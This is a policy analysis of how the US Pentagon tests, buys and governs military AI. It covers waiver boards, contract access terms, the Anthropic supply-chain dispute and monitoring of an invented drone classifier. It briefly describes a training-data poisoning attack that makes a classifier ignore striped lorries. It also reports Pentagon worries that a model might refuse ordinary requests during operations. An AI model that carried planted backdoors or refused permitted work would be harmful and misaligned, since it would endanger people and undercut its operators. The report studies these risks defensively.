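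Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* links the debate to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the AI company that refused to remove contractual limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes another Senate proposal, which would create a robotics command with its own budget and operational test authority. The command would know its drones well, but its own success would depend on the systems it was testing. Congress created the operational test office because of this kind of conflict.

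### The assessment framework in section 1533

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act is broader. It concerns AI models of all kinds, including those used in offices, and orders the secretary to set up a cross-functional team to develop a standard way of assessing them. The head of the Pentagon AI office leads the team. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) lists what the assessment framework must contain:

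- performance standards
- requirements for documenting how developers made a model
- test procedures
- compliance with ethical principles
- methods of assessment and the periods for validating models
- security requirements
- a way to reuse assessments by other government agencies

The team must also match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use, and develop a process for reviewing and approving uses, which could become a real power to refuse them. However, the law leaves the performance standards to the team and doesn't state what should happen to a system that fails an assessment. The lack of numerical standards is defensible, since an error rate that suits a payroll model would be useless for a weapon, but it is harder to defend leaving out the consequences of failure.

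The choice of members also favours adoption. They come from the offices responsible for AI, information technology, research and buying. The operational test office is not among them, although the secretary can add it. Congress also gave the team the purpose of enabling "rapid development or procurement". Kraus thinks the framework may be less safety-oriented than the law suggests, because the current leadership tolerates more risk.

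| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The secretary sets up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The secretary names the organisations that lead on AI in each field |
| 1 June 2027 | The team completes the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | The secretary completes the assessment of all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The team ends, after the secretary has named a successor |

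The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. Congress didn't require a public announcement, so outsiders might not know whether the team was created. In their July 2026 review of the act, Basumallik and colleagues discuss the June deadline but don't report whether the Pentagon met it. They also looked for a steering committee on advanced AI, which the same act requires, and found no public materials showing whether it existed. They say this isn't necessarily a cause for concern, because the Pentagon has no duty to report it.

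The schedule is slow for a technology whose developers will release several generations of models between the passage of the law and the first compulsory assessments. The June presidential memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update its procurement processes within 120 days so it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. If the Pentagon did so on time, it changed how it buys models about eight months before the deadline for deciding how to assess them.

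The definition of a "major" AI system may be the largest gap. The system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, support military operations or other departmental work, and be part of, or materially affect, an information system where a security failure would do serious damage. Systems that are still only in development or testing don't count. An AI assistant for personnel records could easily meet the threshold, while a targeting system with 60 trained operators would not. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about the most powerful systems, which may have few users. The number of users is a poor measure of how many people a weapon could kill by mistake, though it is a reasonable measure of how widely a fault in office software would spread.

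### Where civilian AI rules stop

Civilian law doesn't fill these gaps. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the use, so a company that sells a vehicle detector to both an army and a civilian police force may have to comply with the act for the police version.

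The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for AI in federal agencies, makes a similar exception. Its April 2025 memoranda on using and buying AI exclude AI that is part of a national security system. By law, such systems include those used to command forces, those that form part of a weapon and those that directly support a military mission, but not routine business systems such as payroll. The memoranda would generally require the Pentagon to test a model for screening civilian job applicants before using it, and to assess its effects on people, but they would not cover a model that helped choose targets.

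These exemptions exist partly because European governments have kept national security largely in their own hands and the law of war already governs the use of weapons. A public register of military AI could also help an enemy. But the law of war doesn't set an error rate for an image classifier or require an independent test set. An exemption from civilian rules therefore leaves the armed forces to write their own technical rules, waive them and decide how much the public may know. The June presidential memorandum ordered a separate governance policy for AI in national security systems. The budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for those systems, had 90 days to issue it, according to Small Wars Journal.

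### The Barrier Removal Board

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department had to eliminate "blockers". He listed data sharing, security approvals (authorisations to operate), testing and certification, contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

Test officials could read Hegseth's wording as a promise of help or as a warning. Removing blockers *to* testing could mean giving testers more ranges and better tools, but the reference to "other policies that inhibit" fielding implies that testing is one of the inhibiting policies. Hegseth repeated the list in a speech at SpaceX. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

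Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. It can't let a major programme skip the approval of its operational test plan, because Congress requires that approval, but it could waive the rule on independent test sets or the requirement for data cards and model cards. The board can waive more of the testing for middle-tier programmes than for major ones, because less of it is required by statute.

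It is unclear whether the board could also waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. The review is non-statutory because it comes from a directive, but the directive reserves the power to waive it for the deputy secretary. If the board did waive the review, section 1061 would presumably still require a notice to Congress, because it applies to any waiver of the directive. The section would not require a notice if the board waived the manual on testing AI.

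The arrangement also gives one official an unusual number of roles. The under secretary for research and engineering sets policy for developmental testing, supervises the Pentagon AI office and is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The under secretary now also runs the board that can waive test requirements. An under secretary who takes testing seriously could use these powers to fix rules that waste testers' time, but one who cares mainly about speed would face few internal obstacles to waiving test requirements.

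The memorandum does not require anyone to record the board's reasons, set an end date for a waiver or tell operators which tests a programme skipped. A short public log would reveal too much about some weapons, but a classified log would still let auditors check the decisions later. Without a record, a unit might reasonably assume that its system had passed tests the programme had skipped.

A power to waive also changes how people treat the remaining rules. Programme managers who know that the board meets every month may plan to ask for a waiver instead of paying for a test. The rule then becomes negotiable, and someone needs enough time and expertise to argue against the waiver. The operational test office and the AI office's Responsible AI Division are both short of staff, so neither is well placed to contest requests every month.

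Hegseth's measures of success add to the pressure. The AI office must track how quickly programmes deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. The strategy does not require a similar count of accidents or near misses. A serious accident would probably reduce the measured mission impact, but a manager who suspended a model for a month to investigate a near miss would lower its usage figures and might lose funding as a result.

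### The argument for speed

The argument for the board has three premises: rivals are adopting military AI quickly enough that the United States could lose its advantage, review causes much of the American delay, and the delay does more harm than the failures that review would prevent. If all three are true, the Pentagon should remove reviews, but the argument doesn't justify a waiver for any system for which one of them is false.

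In the unclassified memorandum, Hegseth describes military AI as a race but gives no figures for any rival's pace. He writes that the United States must "build on its lead", so he is claiming that it could fall behind, not that it already has. There is some support for this premise from the Defense Science Board, which had no part in the 2026 policy. The board had found in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) that rapidly improving enemy capabilities were challenging the current approach to testing. Classified intelligence may make the case much stronger. But even a close race only shows that time is valuable, and the Pentagon could save time in many places besides testing.

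The evidence suggests that delay largely has causes other than testing. GAO reports that programmes often blame their lateness on problems found in tests, but it considers the tests often only the "canary in the coal mine". Programmes start from unrealistic business cases, including optimistic assumptions about test results, and the tests then reveal that the plan was wrong. If a truck's brakes fail a test in year six, skipping that test would bring the delivery date forward but leave the brakes faulty.

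The Pentagon has also tried to speed up acquisition before. GAO found that in 2019, shortly before the department rewrote its acquisition rules to go faster, major programmes expected to take an average of 10 years to deliver a first capability. By 2025 the average was about 12 years. The two samples contain different programmes, so the increase doesn't show that the new rules slowed delivery, but it does suggest that rewriting rules is not enough to speed it up.

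The memorandum's complaint is stronger for software. In a hypothetical 12-year programme with one year of operational testing, abolishing the tests would save about 8% of the time. If developers instead wrote an update in four weeks and then waited 26 weeks for security approval, the approval would take 87% of the time. The complaint can therefore be right about a model that changes every month even if it is mostly wrong about a warship. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which long approvals would make impossible. Congress partly accepts the complaint. The fiscal 2026 act sets mandatory timelines for approving cloud software and, according to Kraus, creates an alternative test pathway for new software programmes.

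GAO and the Defense Science Board agree that current testing is too slow, but they want testing to continue throughout development rather than shrink. The Defense Science Board also calls for better digital tools, a trained workforce, and closer links between testing, training and operations. It observes that people learn a good deal about a system only after formal testing has ended. That supports Hegseth's wish to put systems in operators' hands early and collect feedback within days, provided somebody uses the feedback to judge safety. GAO completed its analysis before the Pentagon announced its wider reforms in November 2025, so the audit can't show whether those reforms will work.

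Whether delay does more harm than failure depends on the system. Let $c$ be the harm per month of not having it, $D$ the length of the review in months, $p$ the chance that the review finds and removes a serious fault, and $F$ the harm that this fault would have caused. The review is worth the wait if

$$pF > cD, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{cD}{F}$$

In a hypothetical case, enemy drones kill one soldier a month at a base, and a new gun would shoot them all down. A review would take three months and might find a fault that would make the gun destroy a friendly helicopter with 20 people on board. Three soldiers would die during the review, so it is worth the delay only if it has more than a 15% chance of finding the fault. At a quieter base that loses one soldier every ten months, the threshold falls to 1.5%, so the same review could be well worth the wait there even if it would be a mistake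 at the first base.

Hegseth doesn't make this distinction. He tells the Pentagon to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", which in effect fixes $c$ at a high value for every system, including those that no unit urgently needs. In section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, by contrast, Congress ordered the Pentagon to weigh the harm of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risk when it sets security requirements for suppliers, which requires a comparison each time. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the Pentagon will do this rigorously without pressure from Congress.

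The hardest number to estimate is $p$, because officials learn whether a system has serious faults mainly by testing it. A blanket waiver therefore removes the information they would need to judge whether the waiver was justified. Every copy of a learned component also has the same faults, so a single fault can affect many units at once. The equation also leaves out who gets hurt. Delay mostly endangers a country's own troops, whereas a targeting error may kill civilians, who have no representative at the board's meetings.

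The memorandum's defenders are right that traditional review processes record the risk of acting much more carefully than the risk of waiting. Nobody has to formally accept the deaths that a delayed system would have prevented. Counting delay as a risk corrects that bias. But an official who counts it has to compare it with the other risks, and a waiver that skips the tests removes the results needed to estimate them.

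### Faster approval that keeps a record

Hegseth's later instructions on counter-drone systems deal with this problem better than his AI strategy does. He signed them on 28 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected version in November. The instructions apply to equipment that detects or stops drones, whether or not it uses machine learning.

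According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Every obstacle to approval gets a named owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's front office, so an unanswered request goes to someone senior for a decision instead of being approved or refused by default.

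Signed refusals are a good idea because they require officials to give reasons that others can check. They are less useful if approvals need no comparable explanation, because a busy official who can approve with a signature but must write a page to refuse will probably approve more doubtful cases.

The instructions also forbid a service from repeating another service's safety review of the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk. This mostly avoids wasted work for a gun mount, but its effect on a learned component depends largely on what counts as "material". Suppose the Army has cleared a drone detector for use over a desert, and the Navy wants to use the same version over a harbour full of gulls. The detector may perform much worse there, even though its parameters and purpose haven't changed. The Navy could reuse the Army's evidence about the software and its security,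 but would still need new tests with gulls.

Officials can also grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, while the remaining paperwork continues. Unlike a waiver, this still requires the missing evidence. A base under attack could receive the drone gun after two weeks of essential tests, while testers finish the other ten weeks. Until then, the base would be banned from firing it when friendly helicopters are in the area. The approval should have an end date, because otherwise the base may still be using the gun on an interim approval three years later, when everyone has forgotten which tests were missing.

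## What the buyer must secure in requirements and contracts

An interim approval works only if someone can still obtain the missing evidence, and once the purchase is made, that depends largely on the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sought generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. FEMA was short of time, so it used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials then couldn't require the supplier to test further after the award.

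A buyer has the most bargaining power before signing the contract, while several companies are still competing for the work. After that, only the chosen company can give testers access to the model, and it can refuse or set its own price.

### What each level of access lets testers check

With output-only access, testers send inputs to a model and see its answers, which is enough to measure an error rate. For the invented drone classifier, testers could submit images of all 59,900 protected objects and count the wrong proposals. But if the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier receives the test images and could train the next version on them, or change the model after the test. A sealed copy on the buyer's computer avoids both problems without revealing how the model works.

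With the model's weights (its learned parameters), testers can take a digital fingerprint of the exact version, attempt formal proofs and search for failures much faster. Suppose they want the small change to a picture that most reduces the invented classifier's score $s$ for "ambulance". With outputs alone, they can nudge one pixel value $x_j$ at a time by a small amount $\epsilon$ and see how far the score moves:

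$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{s(x+\epsilon e_j)-s(x)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $e_j$ means that only value $j$ changes. Estimating every slope once for a picture with 3,072 values takes 3,073 queries. A high-definition frame has about six million values, so one round would take about a week at a tenth of a second per query. With the weights, a computer can calculate all the slopes in a single pass that takes only a few times as long as one query. More efficient search methods need fewer queries, but having the weights still saves a great deal of time.

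Training data and development records can reveal faults that are unlikely to show up in a model's outputs or weights. Suppose an attacker added 200 pictures of army lorries with a white stripe on the roof to the invented classifier's training data, all labelled "ambulance". The classifier would ignore any lorry with that stripe. A random test set would contain no striped lorries, and someone reading the model's millions of weights would see no obvious sign of the fault. Someone who searched the training data for mislabelled lorries might find the pictures in an afternoon.

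| What testers want to know | Outputs only | Weights as well | Training data and records as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model make mistakes on new images? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which version produced the result? | Only with a sealed copy | Yes | Yes |
| Can a verifier prove a property of the model? | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Did the developer train on any of the test images? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the records are complete |
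| How many versions did the developer try? | No | No | Yes, if the records are complete |

Buyers with full access still need ordinary testing, because they can't work out the error rate from training records, even complete ones. Some suppliers also can't provide everything. For example, a company that adapted another firm's model may never have seen the original training data, and the buyer should find this out before signing.

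### Terms for a checkable contract

A contract for the invented classifier might contain the following terms, all of them invented too:

| Term | Possible content | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable requirement with an operating envelope | The model wrongly proposes at most 1 in 20,000 separate protected objects, in daylight and within the approved region | A model that meets its target only on easy images |
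| Data rights | The buyer may inspect the training images, labels and records, and reuse them for retraining | Missing seasons, wrong labels, or test images in the training set |
| Test rights | The buyer's testers may run any test, including attacks, and report the results without the supplier's consent | Errors that the supplier's own tests missed |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model or to a model it builds on | A version in service that nobody has approved |
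| Incident reporting | The supplier reports serious errors within three days, including those other customers find | A rare fault that has not yet appeared in the buyer's own units |
| Right to retest | The buyer may repeat the tests at any time, with the supplier's help | Performance that has declined as conditions changed |
| Right to withdraw | The buyer may stop using the model, or return to an earlier version, without penalty | None by itself, but it limits the harm from the other faults |

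The first row must specify what the testers will count, which should be separate objects rather than near-identical video frames. It should also state how many errors the test allows and who chooses the images.

Some contract terms are of little use without others. A buyer who is notified of a change also needs the right to test the new version. If a unit has no other way of finding targets, a right to withdraw the system is of little use to it, so the buyer may also need the supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has passed its tests.

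### GAO's review of 13 purchases

Federal buyers have often lacked such terms. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions: four each at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Between October 2024 and April 2026, it analysed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. It chose the cases for variety, not at random, so the results can't show how common any problem is.

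The auditors also spoke to the Department of Commerce, bringing the number of agencies to five. They took the difficulties that most of the five had raised, grouped the most common into six areas, and then confirmed that all five had faced them. The agreement among the agencies is therefore partly a result of how the auditors chose the difficulties.

| Area of difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | Veterans Affairs staff struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier |
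| Government data and intellectual property | FEMA lacked the rights to share a damage-assessment model's outputs with state partners |
| Slow purchasing and unsuitable contracts | Veterans Affairs leaders said ordinary contracts could take two years to award |
| Requirements and contract terms | Project Maven's early contracts lacked AI requirements |
| Early testing and continuous evaluation | Officials at the US standards institute said no universal AI tests existed yet |
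| Pricing and total cost | A supplier asked the Army for about $300,000 per vehicle per year |

Maven is the closest real case to the invented classifier, because it picks out potential targets in imagery for people to assess. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get the technology quickly. Officials later found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, because the contracts did not state clearly enough what the suppliers had to deliver. They are now adding performance requirements and metrics before awarding follow-on contracts.

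Maven's officials had more trouble with data rights. Before awarding contracts, they had to work out which rights they would need so that other companies could compete for the work later. They held a two-day meeting on this with lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff, and still wanted more training afterwards. Their later contracts have more specific terms on data ownership. A small programme office with one contracting officer is unlikely to get this right without help, given that one of the Pentagon's best-known AI programmes found it hard.

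FEMA officials noticed that their damage-assessment model was poor at telling types of dwelling apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but made no record of this, and FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months. It has since retired the tool. A contract term requiring incident reports would have left a written record for the next FEMA office to use the same contract.

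Most of the contracts GAO reviewed in depth were for services, in which the supplier keeps providing the AI and its outputs. AI needs continuing assessment, so the auditors think a service is often the better choice. But a customer who buys outputs may never receive the weights, and the supplier can easily change the model, so a service contract needs stronger terms on access and notice. Suppliers can also add AI that no contract terms cover. When the General Services Administration bought maintenance software, the supplier included a chatbot that the agency had not requested.

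GAO recommended that all four agencies systematically collect lessons from their purchases, including good contract clauses, and all four agreed. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI already contains some useful wording, such as its call for independent test sets that resemble the data the system will handle in service. Weapons programmes don't have to follow the memorandum, but they can copy its wording.

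### An invented programme on the software pathway

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's rules would prompt a programme to secure what it needs. They followed a hypothetical programme called Targeting AI through the planning phase of the software pathway and compared it with a hypothetical flight-planning program without machine learning. Targeting AI combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and it has to run near the front, where connections are poor.

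At five points they checked whether the rules and guidance gave the programme office explicit, partial or no support. Only testing received the "explicit" rating. The other four areas were partial:

- **Data.** Programmes must plan for data rights, but no rule tells them to specify where training data came from, how good the labels must be or how to track versions of a dataset.
- **Security and traceability.** Security rules are strong, but programmes need not keep a record that links each release to its data, weights and software. After a targeting failure, engineers might be unable to tell poisoned data from a software attack.
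- **Support in service.** No standard trigger tells a programme when falling performance calls for retraining or a new approval.
- **Human oversight.** The Pentagon's principles call for it, but no required planning document or review checks that an operator can actually override the system.

The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner. Lugo and Davis therefore propose a separate branch of the software pathway for AI. Its planning documents would need an annex on training and test data, triggers for retraining and withdrawal, and a record linking each dataset to the weights trained on it.

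Even their mixed ratings may be too generous. They rated testing as explicit only because they counted supplementary guidance from the Pentagon AI office, and they warn that a programme office that overlooks this guidance may use tests designed for ordinary software. Their rating for in-service support relies partly on the budget office's memorandum, which wouldn't bind a real targeting system.

The scenario method also has limits. Only one of the two researchers assigned the ratings, because the other had much less experience of defence buying, so nobody measured whether a second rater would agree. The flight planner uses established data with known owners, which makes the contrast sharper than it might be with a conventional program whose data were less orderly. An invented programme can show what the rules leave out, but not how real offices deal with the gaps. A capable manager could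 already write every missing item into a contract. GAO's cases suggest that many don't, although GAO looked at a much wider range of purchases.

### What CSIS proposes for Britain

Lugo and Davis concentrate on planning documents, which bind the programme office, while most of CSIS's contract proposals for the UK would bind the supplier. The Ministry of Defence's standard contract conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents, but CSIS finds that they don't cover training data, weights or the settings needed to run a model.

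JSP 936, the ministry's AI directive, gives the ministry less help in securing access than CSIS's description suggests. The wording CSIS quotes states only that contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models. CSIS describes this as a right of access to weights, training data and evaluation code, though it also notes that such access depends on the supplier's cooperation.

Two of CSIS's six recommendations concern contracts. The ministry would write standard clauses on rights to weights, settings, and training, evaluation and operational data. Above a threshold that CSIS does not specify, suppliers would also have to name the outside models and components they use and the countries where the system runs. They would have to give notice before withdrawing or materially changing a service, and supply the tools to move it to another provider. Contracts would fund monitoring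 and retraining for the system's whole life and set the conditions that prompt a decision to retrain.

CSIS also recommends escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the training data, weights and settings in case the supplier fails or refuses access. This protects the ministry if a small company goes bankrupt, but it doesn't help a tester who needs the weights before approval. Someone also has to check that the stored copy is complete and matches the version in service. A supplier could deposit version 3 and forget to replace it when version 7 enters service.

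CSIS proposes that the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers, who currently check only an organisation's processes, make routine retraining decisions. They would need more technical staff to do so.

The other four recommendations are meant to make such contracts usable: trained buyers, a shared vocabulary for describing AI systems, a permanent place to test them, and a market of outside assurance firms. The ministry could hire those firms independently of the supplier. The US Army's Project Linchpin already has a contract for test and evaluation services, so there is some precedent. However, CSIS reasons from policy documents and doesn't report a trial of any of its clauses.

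### Trade secrets and cost

Suppliers have good reasons to resist some of these terms. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for it, and training records may reveal methods that took years to develop. Suppliers may also have licensed data that they aren't allowed to share. CSIS warns that the ministry's existing terms can disadvantage small firms that depend on keeping their intellectual property. GAO lists intellectual property among the worries of companies that don't usually sell to the US government.

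Most of this objection applies to ownership and copying. A reviewer can inspect weights and training data in a secure room at the supplier's offices, under a confidentiality agreement, and leave with only the findings. The buyer can separately buy the right to retrain the model if it needs it. A supplier that refuses even supervised inspection asks the buyer to trust evidence that nobody outside the supplier has checked. That is not acceptable for a component that proposes targets, though it may be for a payroll chatbot.

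Cost is a fair objection too, because suppliers will charge for extra rights and for the staff who answer testers' questions. Demanding terms could also deter small firms from bidding. But access may cost little compared with other charges. The Army rejected the $300,000 proposal in GAO's table, which was for targeting software on the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, and would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet. If the supplier had asked for another $10 million to let testers inspect the model, that would have added about 2% to the first year's licence fees.

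### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

Contracts can also limit what the buyer does with a model. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, since 2024, but such limits led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In January 2026, while the two sides were negotiating, Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in his AI strategy to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

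According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment in autumn 2025, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also regarded the two limits as essential to its purpose, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

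The Pentagon argued mainly that the government, not a company, decides how to fight. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, the Pentagon cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would breach its terms.

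Anthropic did not give way by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The courts have since split:

- On 27 August 2026, the district court in California ruled against the designation under one law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.
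- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and other outlets reported. This law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did.

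The appeals court's ruling leaves Anthropic excluded from the defence contracts that the second designation covers, even though a permanent injunction blocks the first. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still undecided on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it.

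The judges had to decide whether Hegseth could lawfully exclude Anthropic, not how often Claude makes mistakes. A restriction on use isn't evidence about safety either. The limits in Anthropic's contract were only promises by the customer. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so they did not change Claude's error rate. Anthropic's statement that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare is more relevant, because a developer usually knows its model's weaknesses best. But a buyer should still ask for the tests behind such a statement and repeat them.

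Testers can check for the refusals the Pentagon fears in the same way. If they sent a model 3,000 independent, representative requests and it refused none, they could claim with 95% confidence that it refuses fewer than about 1 in 1,000. The appeals court was also concerned that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. A buyer can reduce that risk by running a fixed version on its own computers and testing every update before installing it, though this can't remove behaviour that the model learned in training.

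An "any lawful use" clause lets the buyer decide how to use the model, but doesn't specify the conditions in which the model works. Using the hypothetical classifier at dusk might be lawful even though nobody has tested it in that light. A contract can keep the clause and also state the operating envelope within which the supplier guarantees performance. The supplier would have to disclose every weakness it knows of, but would have no veto over operations. This wouldn't have settled Anthropic's objection to surveillance, which was about more than reliability, but it would have tied the argument about autonomous weapons more closely to evidence.

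Suppliers must also feel safe disclosing weaknesses. In a court filing reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former senior officials argued that companies will hesitate to set safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The officials were supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, and nobody has measured such an effect. But a supplier that expects to lose its defence business for writing "not reliable enough for this use" has a reason to leave the sentence out, and the buyer's testers would then have to find the weakness themselves.

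## Keeping an approval valid: updates, general-purpose models and agents

An approval covers one version of a component, used within one operating envelope for one purpose. Suppose an official has approved version 7 of the invented drone classifier to point out possible vehicles to trained operators, in daylight and within one region. The approval no longer applies if the supplier installs version 8, if the unit moves to another country, or if a commander starts using the classifier to count traffic at a border crossing. The software stays the same in the last two cases, so a programme that checks only for new versions will miss these changes.

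A contract can require the supplier to announce changes, but the buyer still has to work out how each one affects the evidence for the approval. This process, which engineers call change control, involves classifying the change, repeating any tests whose results it may have invalidated, and monitoring the component in service. If performance falls, an official restricts the component's use, reverts to an earlier version or withdraws it.

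### Deciding which tests to repeat

A safety case makes this easier because it links each piece of evidence to a claim. The case for the invented classifier had five supporting claims, and different changes cast doubt on different ones:

| Change (all invented) | Claims in doubt | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The screen frames proposals in red instead of yellow | Operators reject 90% of wrong proposals | Trials with planted errors |
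| The supplier compresses the model for a smaller computer | The false-alarm rate and the installed version | The full independent test, on the new computer |
| The supplier retrains the model on more images | The false-alarm rate, the rejection rate and the installed version | The full independent test, and operator trials with the new version's mistakes |
| The unit moves from farmland to a city | The number of protected objects, the false-alarm rate and the rejection rate | New counts, new test images and new operator trials |
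| The weapon fires if the operator doesn't answer within ten seconds | All five, because this is a new use | A new hazard analysis, a new approval and probably the senior review for autonomous weapons |

The red frame could make operators more willing to accept a proposal, and the whole safety claim depends on how often they refuse. A software team would probably still call the change cosmetic. The supplier also has a motive to describe every change as minor, because the description determines how much testing follows. Someone other than the supplier should therefore classify changes.

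### A better average and a worse ambulance

Suppose the supplier retrains the invented classifier on images from a dusty season and offers version 8. The share of all vehicles that it labels correctly rises from 96% to 97%. It also wrongly proposes fewer protected objects overall. The true rates, which the testers can't see, are these:

| Protected objects | Share of the total | Version 7 | Version 8 |
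|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances | 5% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| All others | 95% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The overall rate for version 8 is the average of its two rates, weighted by how common the objects are:

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{200{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{68{,}000}$$

That rate is better than version 7's and well within the limit of 1 in 20,000. But version 8 is ten times as likely as version 7 to propose an ambulance as a target. Around a hospital, where half the protected objects might be ambulances, version 8's overall rate would be about 1 in 9,800, or about twice the limit.

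Repeating the original test would probably not reveal this. The test's 59,900 protected objects include about 3,000 ambulances, and version 8 has a 55% chance of getting all of them right. It is also more likely than version 7 to complete the whole test without an error (41% against 30%). Testers would need about 15,000 ambulances to have a 95% chance of seeing version 8 make at least one mistake.

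Comparing the two versions on the same images is more sensitive. The classifier gives each vehicle a score and proposes it only if the score is above a threshold, say 0.9. If version 8 scores most of the 3,000 ambulances closer to the threshold than version 7 did, that is a warning sign even though no ambulance has crossed the threshold. The testers can then look at the ambulances whose scores moved furthest, work out what they have in common and collect more images like them. The comparison doesn't measure the error rate, so it can't replace the test, but it shows where to focus further testing.

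A rule against any update that makes the model worse at recognising any class of vehicle would reject most updates, even harmless ones. If testers check 20 classes separately and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one class will seem to have got worse when none has. It is more practical to name the critical classes in advance, such as ambulances and school buses, and give each its own limit and enough test images to check it.

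### Monitoring, restriction and rollback

In its manual on testing AI, the Department of Defense calls for operational testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue while the system is in service. It is less certain that this will happen in practice, since respondents for three of the ten projects in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would monitor the outputs.

Suppose a fleet of 200 of the invented drones flies one mission each per day, with 20 protected objects per mission. At the limit of 1 in 20,000, the fleet would produce six wrong proposals on average in 30 days. If officials investigate whenever the count reaches 11, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 4% of months. If the error rate has doubled, the count will trigger an investigation in about 65% of months. A lower trigger would catch more real problems but cause more unnecessary investigations.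 These figures assume that errors occur independently and that someone reviews the recordings. A log of rejected proposals isn't enough, because it omits wrong proposals that operators accepted.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an alarm that keeps updating its own baseline can miss a slow decline. If the error rate grows by 5% a month and reviewers compare each month only with the one before, no month looks alarming, but after two years the rate has more than tripled. Reviewers should therefore also compare each month with the results that supported the approval.

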